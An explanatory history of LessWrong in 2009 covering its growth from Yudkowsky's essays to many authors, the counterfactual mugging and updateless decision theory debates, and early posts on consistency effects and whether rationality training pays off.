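# LessWrong's other writers in 2009

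## How did LessWrong come to have many authors?

LessWrong is a community blog about human rationality, the skill of forming true beliefs and acting well on them. It opened in February 2009 with a collection of essays by one writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He is an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By the end of March, more than thirty other people had published articles on the site.

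The site grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily from August 2007. According to LessWrong's history page, his reasons dated back to SL4, a mailing list he had started around 2001, where his correspondents' reasoning exasperated him. He tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. After a period of AI safety research, he went back to teaching. He hoped to return to the research and leave behind a culture that would keep producing AI safety researchers, which required a blog that didn't depend on his daily posts.

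The new site started with Yudkowsky's old posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The short history on the EA Forum dates the founding to early March 2009, while LessWrong's own pages give February, probably because they count different events as the launch. Yudkowsky put up an About page on 23 February and two days later asked readers how they had become rationalists, but users in general could not publish articles until 5 March. The archive of LessWrong (2009) has fifty posts dated from 22 January to 4 March, of which 47 are by Yudkowsky, two are by Hanson and one is a test image.

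LessWrong ran on a modified copy of the code behind Reddit, the link-sharing site. The software let readers vote on every post and comment, and nested each reply under the comment it answered. According to a later edition of LessWrong's About page, Trike Apps hosted and maintained the site, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute provided it.

### From reader to author

Newcomers to LessWrong started by commenting. Other users voted their comments up or down, and the running total was their karma. At 20 karma, they could publish a top-level post, an article with its own page. Yudkowsky (2009) announced the rule on 5 March in *Posting now enabled*. He added that an administrator could "temporarily bless" somebody who had fewer points, though he did not expect to do it much. Readers judged articles after they were published, whereas Overcoming Bias had screened contributions in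 advance.

Twenty points was easier to reach than it looked. The software automatically cast each commenter's own vote for every new comment, so twenty comments that nobody else voted on would have been enough. Yudkowsky knew about the flaw but gave it low priority. A user called swestrup, who had 19 points, posted a comment asking how downvotes affected karma and noting that the comment itself should bring the total to 20. Its score then moved between +1 and −2 as readers voted it up and down. Around 8 April, Yudkowsky announced a correction in a post listed as *Zero-based karma coming through* in *2009 Articles* on the LessWrong wiki.

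The threshold also affected how people voted. Kaj Sotala, who soon became a regular author, admitted on 5 March that he had upvoted a rather bland comment because it already had a high score. He wrote that he became a lot more careful once karma determined who could post.

Promotion put a published post on the front page. According to the later About page, editors chose posts for substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance. In the first two months, Yudkowsky largely decided what to promote. He mostly followed the votes, but required fewer when he thought a post was good. Writers could also post links with just a short description, though he warned that he might not promote them.

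Yudkowsky set few rules about subject matter. When steven0461 asked whether posts had to be about rationality or could apply it to some other topic, Yudkowsky called the second option "a dangerous path to go down, at least for now", but left the question to the voters. He suggested that readers should demand more enlightenment from a post the further it strayed from the subject of rationality.

Yudkowsky did intervene on one subject. Overcoming Bias had spent much of the winter on the Singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people could transform the world abruptly, and he did not want the new site to do the same. The About page asked users to avoid the Singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009. LessWrong's wiki entry *Topic that must not be named*, titled after the users' joke about the ban, says that they called the Singularity Institute "The Institute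 that Must Not be Named". One user asked whether the ban covered puzzles about Omega, an imagined being that predicts people's choices and never lies. Evidently it did not, since Vladimir Nesov published counterfactual mugging, a puzzle of this kind, on 19 March. In May, after the ban's end date, a user called Roko posted *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, named after the hostile AI in the Terminator films.

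### Who the writers were

Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk wrote the first LessWrong article by anyone other than Yudkowsky and Hanson. They asked whether bad habits of discussion help harmful ideas spread, as poor hygiene helps disease spread. Yudkowsky (2009) recommended the article to readers of Overcoming Bias in *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, on the day he opened LessWrong to other authors. One reader replied by asking why there had to be two sites.

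Several early authors had ties to Yudkowsky's earlier projects. Carl Shulman and James Miller had written guest posts for Hanson and Yudkowsky's late 2008 debate about how quickly an AI could improve itself. Salamon recruited for the Singularity Institute and posted its call for volunteers and interns on LessWrong in late April. Some users came through SL4.

The best evidence about the rest is a survey by Yvain, who now writes as Scott Alexander and was the most prolific of the new authors that spring. *Survey Results* (Yvain, 2009) reported in May on 166 respondents, who had spent an average of 13.6 months in the community around the two blogs. LessWrong was then about three months old. Yvain roughly estimated that the average respondent had read half of Overcoming Bias. LessWrong therefore inherited most of its active public, who became able to publish in March.

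The 166 respondents were a narrow group, with 160 men and five women. Their median age was 25. Of the 158 who gave their race, 148 were white. The 138 usable answers on politics came from 62 libertarians, 53 liberals, 17 socialists and six conservatives. Of the 164 who gave usable answers on religion, 139 were atheists, including five who called themselves spiritual. About three quarters of those who described their moral theory were consequentialists, people who judge acts by their outcomes. The mean self-reported IQ was just under 146, which Yvain said was hard to trust. One commenter feared an echo chamber of engineers and programmers venturing into other people's fields. The near absence of women was part of the background to a dispute over sexist language in July.

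The survey also asked about the future. The median guess for the date of the Singularity was 2067. On average, respondents gave humanity a 73% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people, and gave a person frozen at death today a 22% chance of being revived. Three respondents had signed up to be frozen. Yvain also tested calibration with one question, asking when Edison patented the light bulb (1880, according to Yvain's answer key) and how confident people were that their answer was within five years. Their average confidence was 27%, and 30% of the answers were that close, though Yvain suspected that a few people had looked it up.

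People who had read more of Yudkowsky and Hanson had higher karma. Those who had also been around longest were more likely to believe in cryonics (freezing people after death) and in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Overcoming Bias had argued for both at length. Yvain warned that he had run a couple of hundred correlations, so some would appear by chance. The sample was also small by later standards. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* lists turnouts of 1,090 for the survey of late 2011 and 3,083 for that of 2016.

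### What the users built

Some of the site's early institutions came from its users. On 9 March, four days after posting opened, Marcello released the anti-kibitzer, a browser add-on that hid who had written each comment and what it had scored. A post by Johnicholas on information cascades had prompted it. If a reader votes a comment up partly because it already has ten points, the eleventh point adds little information, and the total overstates how many people judged the comment for themselves. Sotala had caught himself voting this way. Yudkowsky wanted to build such features into the site but was short of Python programmers, so he asked for volunteers on 11 March.

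Open threads collected remarks that were too minor or off-topic for an article. Shulman started one on 26 March, a little over an hour after Cyan had posted another. Shulman's got 72 comments and Cyan's got three. gjm started the April thread and proposed posting one at the start of each month. gjm argued that the response to Shulman's thread showed that people wanted open threads even on a site where almost anyone could publish an article. steven0461 started the May thread.

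On 16 April MBlume posted a welcome thread where new users could introduce themselves. In a later version of the post, MBlume explains karma, tells newcomers not to take early downvotes personally, and suggests the thread to anyone who has a subject to teach but not yet enough karma for a top-level post. MBlume also warns religious readers that other users will probably consider the question of God settled. The thread received about 2,000 comments.

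The wiki took longer to set up. On 18 March infotropism posted about a corpus of the community's knowledge, and in early April badger and ciphergoth wrote several posts about a rationalist wiki. A temporary wiki had 163 articles when Yudkowsky mentioned it in his progress report. On 22 April he proposed that the wiki hold the site's concepts, and on 6 May he announced that it was live at its own LessWrong address.

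People also met in person. The user taw organised a first meeting in London in early April and announced a second for early May, and MBlume called one in Santa Barbara for a Saturday in late April. LessWrong's July list shows that Yudkowsky advertised a Bay Area meetup for 12 July, with both his and Hanson's names on the bill. Peter_de_Blanc invited people to a meetup in Philadelphia in December, according to LessWrong's list for that month.

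### Yudkowsky steps back

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Less Wrong: Progress Report*, counted 12,428 comments on 113 articles, 100 of them published since 5 March. The report carries the date 24 April, but a commenter pointed out that it was an edited version of a post a month old, and the numbers bear this out, because the archive holds 100 posts for 8 to 28 March alone. The pace of posting, Yudkowsky wrote, had exceeded his fondest hopes. He concluded that he had underestimated how much the lack of automatic posting on Overcoming Bias had held contributors back. He singled out Yvain for praise. The two top-scoring articles at the time were "Cached Selves", by Salamon and Rayhawk, on how people's past words and acts shape their later beliefs, and Hanson's *Rational Me or We?*

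His claim that the first comment a reader met would be "something highly intelligent" annoyed some people. Marshall, who had deleted his account after a quarrel over his comments, replied that it was just as likely to be "runaway conformity". Another user thought that voters punished disagreement more than a community of rationalists should. A third answered that voters mostly punished disagreement that was badly put, but let badly put agreement pass. Even by this account, a dissenter had to write better than a supporter to earn the same 20 points.

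On 27 April Yudkowsky stopped posting daily after twenty-one months. He planned to write at most one post a week, then take a short holiday, study mathematics and work on a book. He reasoned that others could replace him more easily on LessWrong than in his other work, and that a lasting community had to be able to run without him. Only promoting posts still explicitly depended on him, and he meant to hand that to co-editors.

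By then, other people were writing most of the posts. The archive lists posts by date, fifty to a page, so counting authors is easy.

| Posts dated (2009) | By Yudkowsky | By others | Posts per day, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 January to 4 March | 47 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 to 18 March | 11 | 39 | 5 |
| 19 to 28 March | 11 | 39 | 5 |
| 12 to 24 April | 13 | 37 | 4 |
| 26 April to 8 May | 4 | 46 | 4 |
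| 27 November to 23 December | 7 | 39 | 2 |

Yudkowsky's share dropped suddenly in the days after 5 March. Yvain wrote nine posts in each of LessWrong's mid-March and late-March lists. Yudkowsky was still writing about one post a day in the mid-April list, and two of his four posts in the list that runs into May are farewells. The last row leaves out four posts by KatjaGrace in the December list that have no votes or comments and look like later imports. The remaining 39 posts came from 27 accounts, but by then the site was getting fewer than half as many posts a day as in March. Yudkowsky was writing nearly two a week, more than he had planned.

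Yudkowsky is more prominent when posts are ranked by score. He wrote 23 of the fifty highest-scoring posts from April 2009, according to a May 2025 snapshot of LessWrong's archive, and 17 other people wrote the other 27. Yvain wrote six, including the top two, *Generalizing From One Example* and *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*. These scores include votes cast years later, which can change the ranking. For example, *Cached Selves* had the highest score on the site when Yudkowsky wrote his progress report, but it now has 229 points, behind several other posts from the same month, including his *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, which has 414.

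The lists for the other months are sorted by date, not score, so the closest comparison is the ten highest-scoring posts on each page. In mid-March, Yudkowsky wrote five of the ten, Yvain four and Hanson one. In December, Yudkowsky wrote four, and five other people wrote the remaining six: Wei Dai, AllanCrossman, Roko, Psychohistorian and komponisto.

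## What did Nesov, Wei Dai and others work out about decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posed a puzzle about such choices, called counterfactual mugging. In August, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, proposed a theory that solved it. The theory later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), and people still disagree about whether it is right.

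### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Nesov imagined that Omega, the honest predictor of earlier puzzles, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if the player would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the player must decide whether to pay. To rule out easy reasons for paying, Nesov specified that the player will never meet Omega again and had no chance to sign a contract beforehand. The player also can't appeal to winnings in parallel worlds, since the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them.

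Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. Nesov asked whether giving up the money was still "an example of winning".

An agent that follows either of the two main academic theories refuses to pay. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would cause, and after tails, paying causes only a loss. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good the outcome is likely to be, given the action and everything else the agent knows. An agent that has seen tails gives heads a probability of zero, and paying can't raise that probability.

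Both theories would still favour promising to pay if the chance to promise came early enough. Suppose Omega predicts the player's choice by scanning their brain. A CDT agent will promise only before the scan, because a later promise can't affect the prediction. An EDT agent will promise at any time before it sees the coin, provided it expects its choice to match the one Omega computes. Either agent might also pay after seeing tails if it suspects it is the copy inside Omega's simulation.

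In the comments, one defender of paying imagined that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells the player that it would have given them $10,000, but its simulation of them refused to pay. The player would then wish they had been the sort of person who pays, and such a person pays when asked. An opponent replied that the player had already lost the toss and would never be offered the deal again.

Another commenter turned the puzzle into a story about a lottery with two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. A householder is out, so his friend Bob buys one for him, and it loses. The commenter asked whether the householder should pay Bob back, and some readers thought he should. Others pointed out that the householder has a friendship to protect, and that Bob never made the prize depend on whether the householder would repay a loss.

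A user called Caspian objected by imagining a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Caspian asked why anyone should become a payer if a superintelligence could just as easily reward refusers. One reply was that the player commits to paying only in the exact situation Nesov described. Another was that the puzzle assumes Omega exists, while No-mega is only an unlikely possibility.

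One commenter imagined a box that releases No-mega with probability p and otherwise releases Omega, who tosses the coin. The commenter calculated that committing to pay is better when p is below 9/29, or 31%, but this treats the $100 as $1,000. With $100, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better when p is below about 33%. Caspian was right that the best policy depends on which beings a player is likely to meet, but paying is still better when Omega is far more likely than No-mega.

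In 2013 Carl Shulman pointed out in the same thread that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described an earlier, similar puzzle by Joshua Von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Easwaran's blog post to 30 May 2007. In Von Korff's version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives a gold coin to anyone who would have given a beggar a penny. Von Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions now, so as to maximise present expected utility, and then stick to the plan. Under this rule, the traveller gives the beggar the penny.

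### Wei Dai's theory

Yudkowsky had an unpublished theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs. On 20 July he posted a list of problems he could not solve with it, including counterfactual mugging. Wei Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon, so he built an alternative from the site's discussions and some ideas of his own. He published it on 13 August as *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

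Wei Dai treats the agent as a program, S, that can read its own source code. Its input, X, is a string containing all its memories and sensory data. Its output, Y, is the decision. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, so choosing Y also determines part of how that program runs. The same holds for a program that uses a different routine that always gives the same answers as S. Omega's prediction can therefore depend on S even if Omega never runs S.

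The next step is to treat the physical world as a program that has S inside it. The agent doesn't know which program the world is, so S comes with a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function that scores the ways they might run. For each possible Y, the agent estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. It then outputs the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) × U(E1, E2, E3, …)

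where E1 is a possible run of P1, E2 a possible run of P2, and so on. P_Y is the probability of that combination of runs if the output is Y, and U is its utility. The sum covers all the combinations.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would first use X to rule out some candidate worlds and rescale the probabilities of the rest. TDT keeps this step, so it discards the heads world as soon as it sees tails. Wei Dai left the step out. S can ignore a program that never calls it with input X and doesn't depend on its output in any other way, because the choice of Y makes no difference there. The heads world still counts because it depends on S through Omega's prediction of what S would do on tails. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once."

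Wei Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program. In his version, Omega asks for the money when the coin lands heads, not tails as in Nesov's, but the sums are the same. The agent starts with $100, and Omega predicts perfectly.

| Policy on tails | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

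Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If Omega predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability, p, paying averages 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000p), or $50 + $5,000p. Refusing averages 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000 × (1 − p)), or $5,100 − $5,000p. Paying is better whenever p is above 50.5%, which is only slightly better than a coin toss, because the prize is a hundred times the payment.

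Wei Dai's second example shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red. It earns a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the share of red among the balls left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would give the same answers. The agent's answers depend on the balls it has seen, but it never changes the probabilities it assigns to the possible orders.

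Wei Dai left two problems open. The first is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that an agent hasn't worked out. To compare outputs, S has to know what follows from each, which is often a mathematical question too hard for it to settle. Wei Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the probabilities, but didn't say how it would work.

He later described a case where this gap matters. Two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent that moves second has enough computing power to simulate the first exactly, so it becomes certain of the first agent's move. Its own choice then no longer has any bearing on that move, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. The second agent might have done better by calculating less accurately, but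 Wei Dai's theory doesn't let the agent choose how its intuition module works.

The second open problem is how to translate people's preferences about the physical world, such as wanting to keep their money, into preferences about how programs run, which is the kind S needs. Wei Dai had no method for doing this without distorting the preferences.

### Credit for the solution

Yudkowsky congratulated Wei Dai on possibly solving one of the open problems from July, but found the consequences startling. Suppose that if a coin lands tails, one person wakes up in a red room, and if it lands heads, a googolplex of copies wake up in green rooms and one in a red room. An agent who wakes up in a red room and uses Wei Dai's method would act as if the chance of tails were still 50%. Someone reasoning differently might conclude that the coin almost certainly landed tails, because nearly all the copies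 would see green if it had landed heads.

Yudkowsky thought the puzzle might have come from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Wei Dai replied that both the puzzle and the no-update solution were Nesov's. Dai took credit for understanding Nesov's ideas and restating them more clearly. He also urged Nesov to write longer posts instead of scattered comments, because it was almost impossible to follow him without already having had the same idea.

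Nesov answered that he had been discussing the approach for months and had designed the puzzle to show where it applied. He considered it standard expected-value maximisation, applied to a whole strategy instead of single decisions, and did not think it was new. Drescher then joined the discussion. His book had a similar case, in which an agent rightly gives up $1,000 after learning that it has missed out on a million, but he thought Nesov's version made the point more clearly. Yudkowsky settled for a while on the name "Nesov-Dai decision theory".

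### Other posts around the problem

MBlume asked which probability a player should use when deciding whether to pay. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, posted in July 2009, he replaced the coin with an urn that holds one marble. Omega gives 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red and asks for 1,000 if it is blue. With equal stakes, paying makes sense only if red was more likely than blue, but it is unclear whose estimate to use, and from what time. The player has studied the marble for years and changed his mind several times, and a prediction market he had never heard of has been tracking the odds. One commenter replied that the player has to estimate the odds from some state of partial knowledge, and that it is hard to say which one. It can't include the colour that Omega has just revealed. Wei Dai assumed starting probabilities for the different worlds in his August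 post, so it doesn't settle where they should come from.

On 5 September Nesov published *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which replaced the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. Unlike a coin toss, the digit could not have turned out differently, but a player who hasn't calculated it is just as unsure and would make the same bargain in advance.

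Anna Salamon wrote a series in August and September about what "could" and "would" mean for an agent that is a deterministic program. Such an agent will give only one output, so it is unclear what it means to say that it could give another, and that something would follow if it did. She wrote in the title of one September post that the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation "still leaves us with at least three alternatives".

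On 16 September, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai applied the updateless approach to a problem that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published in 1997. A driver on a road with two identical exits can't remember whether he has already passed one. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability q at each exit, his expected payoff is 4q(1 − q) + q², which is highest at q = 2/3. But once he reaches an exit, he might reason that he is at the first one with probability 3/5, hold that probability fixed, and recalculate the best q as 1/3. His plan would then change even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect when he set out. On Wei Dai's theory, the agent runs the same program with the same input at both exits, so he chooses one q for both and keeps to 2/3.

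cousin_it, who was interested in commitment, recommended Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* that summer. Schelling's book explains how bargainers can gain by visibly giving up some of their options. cousin_it was sceptical about counterfactual mugging, though, and wanted a mathematical statement of it. He offered two. In one, a program that prints 1 loses $100. In the other, a program that prints 1 has an equal chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100. The right answer is plainly 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and he saw no reason why one program should have to do well at both. He asked Nesov for a formulation that would show the theory had any nontrivial use. Nesov replied that it was work in progress.

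### Corrections and criticism

Wei Dai found a fault in his own theory within months. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Under the 2009 version, the agent picks the best output for the input it receives and treats its likely response to the other input as separate. If it expects that response to be $10, it will choose $10 too. In a post of 18 February 2010, Wei Dai instead had the agent first choose a complete policy, with an output for every possible input, and then apply it to the input it receives. In this example, the best policy is to choose $20 whichever way the coin lands.

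Yudkowsky published TDT as a paper in 2010. In October 2017, he and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released a paper on functional decision theory (FDT), which is closely related to UDT. Under FDT, an agent should ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave a particular answer wherever anyone runs it. Yudkowsky and Soares used causal diagrams to work this out. Wei Dai, who had seen drafts, preferred ordinary conditional probabilities because they seemed simpler to him.

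Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his cases, a blackmailer will ruin someone unless the victim makes a single payment of $1. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to attract blackmailers. Schwarz considered this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed. He admitted that neither side could prove its view from neutral premises.

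His technical objection is harder to dismiss. FDT is a mathematical function, so if it actually outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "pay" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. Wei Dai left much the same gap by not specifying his intuition module.

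Schwarz also denied that FDT agents always do better. He imagined a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but believes his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children, and ends up worse off than a CDT agent would.

In 2019 the philosopher Will MacAskill added a more extreme case. A player chooses between two boxes, one of which costs a little money to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times predicted that the player would take that box, so it left a bomb in the other. The player can see the bomb, but under FDT should still take the box that contains it.

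Defenders usually answer by considering the choice from before the prediction. They argue that a player who could commit at that point would accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of death to save some money, much as people accept larger risks by driving. Defenders apply the same reasoning to blackmail. Critics can grant all of this and still deny that a good commitment makes the later act rational. Nesov's commenters had the same disagreement in 2009, over lower stakes.

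The AI researcher Abram Demski defends UDT without calling it perfect, and mentions in *Coherent Care* that he keeps thinking about certain friends who are still unconvinced. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of UDT and sketches conditions under which agents keep their properties over time. This matters for an AI that can rewrite itself, because it has a reason to change its decision procedure if it wishes it had committed to something earlier.

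Wei Dai has become less sure of UDT. In 2023 he wrote that he did not know whether it was even on the right track, and listed seven unsolved problems. One is that people care especially about themselves, here and now, while UDT requires preferences that don't shift with what an agent observes. A selfish person who has seen a coin land tails may not care at all about the person who would have seen heads. Another problem arises in a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, where random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without knowing each other's type. The UDT agents cooperate and the CDT agents defect, so the CDT agents do better, and it is unclear why they would want to switch to UDT. Looking back, he thought UDT had seemed a clear advance partly because nobody knew how long its problems would remain unsolved.

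Wei Dai's work has since moved mostly to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical problems get solved. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, covers whether people need to understand how philosophical problems get solved before they can trust AI's answers to them. It also covers "illegible problems", important ones that hardly anybody notices. His November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes decision theory among the philosophical problems and UDT among the specific ideas that have problems.

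In March 2026 he linked to his 2009 proposal again in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* (2026). The axiom says that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. The post argues that research on UDT has been converging on agents that violate the axiom. Wei Dai had himself questioned in June 2009 whether it holds for people who don't know which of several copies they are.

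## What did Salamon, Alicorn, Sotala and others write about thinking better?

While Nesov and Wei Dai worked on ideal agents, other users wrote about how real people think and how they might think better. In March 2009 Anna Salamon, who later wrote the series on "could" and "would", published an article with Steve Rayhawk on how people talk themselves into beliefs. In April several writers argued over whether studying rationality did anyone much practical good. Alicorn's essays on self-knowledge belong to the same line of work but came out in 2010, though people sometimes date them to 2009.

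### Cached selves

Salamon and Rayhawk argued in *Cached Selves* that people work out what they believe partly by remembering what they have said and done. Someone makes a remark to be polite, or because a salesperson has steered them into it. Later they remember the remark but not any strong pressure to make it, so they take it as a sign of what they really think and keep believing it. Psychologists call these commitment and consistency effects. In one of the article's examples, a newly promoted manager tells employees that following rules is for the best. The manager only wants them to follow the manager's own rules, but may end up believing in rule-following in general.

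A few days earlier, Yvain had written about priming, in which a chance sight or word is supposed to sway a person's judgement for a few minutes. Salamon and Rayhawk thought consistency effects were more worrying because they last longer.

They relied on three experiments. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a tedious task had been interesting. Those paid $1 were more likely to say afterwards that it had been interesting than those paid $20, who still thought it was boring. According to self-perception theory, the $1 group could see no other reason for having called the task interesting, and honestly concluded that they must have enjoyed it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, they did not want to be people who would lie for a dollar, so they persuaded themselves that the lie was true.

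Jonathan Freedman tested actions instead of opinions. He told boys aged seven to nine that it was wrong to play with an attractive battery-operated robot. Some heard a severe threat or had an adult watching them, while others heard a mild threat and were left alone. Later another researcher, apparently unconnected with the first, said they could play with it. Most of the boys who had been severely threatened or watched played with it happily. Most of those who had heard only the mild threat still didn't, as if they had decided for themselves that they didn't want the robot.

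In the third experiment, Freedman and Scott Fraser had someone posing as a volunteer ask homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yards. Only 19% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. A second group had agreed two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign with the same message, and 76% of them accepted the large one. A third group had signed a petition to "keep America beautiful" for what looked like an unrelated organisation, and nearly half of them accepted the large sign. Salamon and Rayhawk found this result unsettling, because a forgettable signature on another subject had apparently changed what people did two weeks later.

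They listed more than a dozen possible remedies, without recommending any. One was to avoid petitions and other prompted speech, as the psychologist Robert Cialdini says he mostly does. Another was to warn people that you often change your mind, so that changing it is easier. "Treat $1 like a gun" meant treating anything you said for a small reward as if someone had forced you to say it. They also suggested taking a friend's opinion as seriously as the one you held ten minutes ago. If two equally sensible friends always end a discussion disagreeing as much as they did at the start, consistency effects may be the reason.

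A reader added "thought quarantine", which meant waiting a day or two before adopting new ideas. The reader needed this most with Yudkowsky's posts, because they conveyed what it felt like to believe his conclusions as well as the reasons for them. Yudkowsky replied that the effect went further than he had intended, but that he thought it important to communicate the experience.

### How the evidence has held up

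In 2021 Salamon added a note to the article saying that she believed most priming studies had failed to replicate, though she had not looked into it in depth. She still used many of the remedies and found them helpful, but told readers not to believe in them on the strength of the studies. The note doesn't quite apply to the article's three main experiments, which are not priming studies in Yvain's sense and have their own replication record.

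The first experiment is an example of induced compliance, in which researchers get people to say something they don't believe with as little visible pressure as possible. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the idea in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after being told they were free to refuse, others wrote one with little choice, and a third group wrote about something neutral. If the theory is right, people who felt free should have changed their opinions more than those who didn't, but the researchers found no significant difference. People who argued against their own view did end up closer to the view they had argued for than people who wrote the neutral essay.

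The study used essays, not payments, so it doesn't directly repeat the $1 experiment. But it undermines the part of Salamon and Rayhawk's mechanism that depends on a lack of outside pressure. It is more consistent with their broader warning that saying a thing can move you towards believing it. The results would also fit a more ordinary explanation, that people find some of their own arguments persuasive. If so, it still makes sense to be careful about what you argue for, but "treat $1 like a gun" would help less, because having been under pressure wouldn't protect you.

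The yard-sign result is an example of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the first fifteen years of research on it and found that the average effect was small. The jump from 19% to 76% is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of signing one petition.

### Does studying rationality pay?

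Yudkowsky argued in early April that rationality should produce results. According to LessWrong's *Less Wrong 2009 articles summaries*, he held that if someone who ignores your idea of rationality predictably and consistently beats you, you should suspect your idea. He conceded the next day that steady progress wasn't guaranteed. The theorems showing that probability theory and decision theory are optimal apply to perfect reasoners, and don't imply that a flawed reasoner who improves a little will do a little better. He thought the large gains came only after a lot of improvement. On 8 April he proposed that teachers of rationality should also have to succeed at something else.

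Yvain answered on 9 April with *Extreme Rationality*. He granted that ordinary good sense is enormously useful, but questioned "x-rationality", the formal techniques taught on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong that go beyond what an intelligent, scientifically literate person already has. He had gained a lot of mental clarity from them, but could think of almost no practical benefits, such as money, status or scientific discovery. Nesov had asked readers to list such benefits, and only a handful had replied. cousin_it raised the question again on 31 March, in a post that got 80 comments, according to LessWrong.

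Yvain's main explanation was akrasia, the failure to do what you have decided is best. He compared willpower to the limiting reagent in a chemical reaction. Once that ingredient runs out, adding more of the others produces nothing extra, and better decisions likewise do little for someone who doesn't carry them out. He also thought that most people already reason well about matters that affect them directly, such as business, and save their wilder ideas for politics and religion. He added that much skill is unconscious, so studying calculus won't make anyone good at pool, even though the shots follow differential equations. He also argued that success depends on so many other things, from height to social skills, that x-rationality might matter no more than fashion sense.

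He guessed that the correlation between x-rationality and success was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in fields like finance. X-rationality would then account for 1% of the differences in people's success, or 4% in those fields (the square of the correlation). He had no data behind the guess, so he proposed an experiment. Readers would count their conscious decisions for a week or a month and note which ones they made rationally, which ones x-rationality had a serious chance of changing, and whether they followed through. When he tried it himself for a few days, he made fewer conscious decisions than he expected, hardly ever used x-rationality, and often ignored his own conclusions, such as that he ought to be studying instead of writing the post.

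The post got 281 comments. One of the more detailed replies listed decisions that people get predictably wrong, such as spending years training for a job without checking what it pays or how likely they are to get it, and trying to persuade others by explaining what they themselves want. Somebody answered that a reminder would fix most of these just as well as a course in rationality would, in a tiny fraction of the time. Another commenter imagined a world where the only way to get very rich is to win a lottery with poor odds. The richest people would all be irrational, because sensible people wouldn't buy tickets, but the sensible people would still do better on average. That weakens Yvain's argument from the many successful people who are notably irrational, though not his argument from the lack of reported benefits.

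Yudkowsky replied that he had developed his techniques to solve a particular problem, building a safe AI, and could not have done the work without them. He said readers were seeing the by-products, which nobody had yet designed for everyday life. He hoped others would extend them to their own problems and report back. Yvain thought this made Yudkowsky a poor test case, because someone whose job is to design a rational mind has an unusual use for theories of rationality. Yvain said doctors already have more good methods than most of them use.

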